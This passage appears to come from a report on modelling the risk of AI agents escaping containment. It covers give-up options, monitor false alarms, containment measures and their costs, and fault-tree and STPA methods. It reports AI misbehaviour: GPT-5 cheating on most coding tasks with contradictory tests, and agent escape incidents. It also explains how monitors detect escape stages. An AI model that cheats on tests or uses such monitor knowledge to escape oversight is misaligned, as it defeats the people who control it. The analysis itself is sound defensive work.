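For an impossible task, s is zero. Suppose e is 1 percent. If the agent never gives up and nobody stops it, it will eventually escape. If it has a 4 percent chance of giving up at each attempt, its chance of ever escaping falls to 20 percent. Adding a monitor with a 5 percent chance of stopping it at each attempt halves this to 10 percent.

Bouke cites an experiment with coding tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the tasks, and giving it the option to flag a task for a human reduced that to 9 percent. The figures don't show whether GPT-5 gave up more often or became less inclined to cheat.

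The option also has to work. In a test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task it could not complete, but the command for doing so was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times, but the incident still affected systems outside the test. Checking the command beforehand would have taken almost no effort.

### False alarms and the cost to legitimate users

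Early scenes give defenders the most time to respond, but harmless agents often take the same actions. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 runs are the start of an escape. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones. A monitor at a later scene might catch the same 9 with one false alarm, because few legitimate tasks involve actions such as logging in to another company's server with someone else's password. But by then staff may have minutes rather than days to respond.

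Combining early signals can improve this trade-off. If two such monitors make independent errors and staff respond only when both raise an alert, they will catch about 8 of the 10 escapes with one false alarm. These numbers are also illustrative. Hugging Face detected the July attack in a similar way, by correlating signals that an AI system had separated from the daily noise.

Staff can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Pausing a run for half an hour after a weak early signal is much less disruptive than shutting down a research cluster, so an organisation can tolerate more false alarms if they lead only to pauses.

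A measure is worth adopting if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. If it lowers the yearly probability of an incident from P_before to P_after, the incident would cause harm H, and the measure costs C a year, its net benefit is

(P_before − P_after) × H − C

For example, if a measure cuts the annual risk of a $50 million incident from 5 to 3 percent, it is worth up to $1 million a year. The measure's cost should include the time that legitimate users lose, which is easy to overlook because it isn't in the security budget.

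| Measure | Effect on the calculation | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage and logins for each agent | Prevents sharing | Agents can't reuse one another's honest work |
| Logins that expire quickly | Undoes solved scenes | Long tasks stop when a login needs renewing |
| Access only to approved sites | Lowers the chance of crossing the boundary | Researchers wait for approval of new sites |
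| Limits on run length | Reduces the number of tries | Agents can't finish some difficult tasks |
| A way to give up | Ends runs that might lead to escape | Agents may abandon tasks they could have solved |
| Automatic pauses after an alert | Raises the chance of a timely response | False alarms delay honest work |

For a service with many customers, the upload cap may cost more than all of these.

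OpenAI allowed the package service because some research needed software from outside. After the attack, it at first blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes, and it removed the package service from them. These are reasonable emergency measures, but if they lasted, researchers would have a strong incentive to seek exceptions, and each exception could become a new track.

### Fault trees and published risk models

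These calculations adapt methods that other industries have used for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the methods to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. An event tree runs forwards from an initial event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. A crime script also runs forwards, so it converts into an event tree quite easily. The script adds detail about the people and conditions at each branch. To build the tree, the analyst must also specify how the branches combine.

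Both kinds of tree work best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance. An agent, unlike a valve, may look for a way around a safety system. Trees also tend to miss harm that occurs without any failure, as when the agent obtained 100 servers through proper approvals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) instead uses a method called STPA, which examines how instructions and feedback pass between the parts of a system. Analysts using STPA check, for example, whether a correct command could come too late, which is likely when people supervise much faster software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also sets aside fault and event trees and selects STPA as one of its three methods.

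Published models of AI risk add quantities that a script leaves out. Murray and colleagues multiply how often attacks begin by their chance of success and the harm they would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, also estimates how many people would attempt each kind of attack and how often. These estimates matter because AI could increase the number of attacks without making each one more likely to succeed.

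Most of the estimates in this method come from experts, who may need up to a month of part-time work for one model. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. Loss of control is harder to estimate because there is no history of similar non-AI events to start from.

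Better tests could supply some of the missing numbers, but few current tests record the data used in the formulas. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 11 had a scored record that distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. Without such a record, an analyst can't tell whether a low escape rate reflects a well-behaved agent or a strong barrier. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead scores each model's overall risk. Across 13 models, the score correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how often the models failed in simulated scenarios. A developer could use such a score to help decide which models need the most protection, but not which scene to protect.

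The weakest assumption in most of these models is that the probabilities are independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that five probabilities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form forty-five, so modellers usually assume that none are. But an AI model that improves at one step of an attack will probably improve at others. If a new model raised the chance of success at all five steps of the illustrative script from 10 to 20 percent, isolated agents would need 3,125 attempts instead of 100,000, and agents that share would need 25 instead of 50.

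Analysts may still be able to rank measures without knowing the true probabilities. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give different estimates of total damage but still rank the same measure as most helpful. Ozer and colleagues tested their ranking 300 times, each time randomly changing every coefficient by up to 25 percent. Layered controls ranked best and weak controls worst every time. In their main results, better monitoring alone cut the probability of an incident from 2.5 to 1.1 percent, while better network isolation alone cut it to 1.9 percent.

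Varying the coefficients doesn't test the model's structure, though, and this model treats each run separately. If agents can share what they find, the best measure may be different, so an analyst should rank the measures once for isolated agents and again for agents that share. A measure that ranks high both times is a safer choice than one that works only when agents are isolated.
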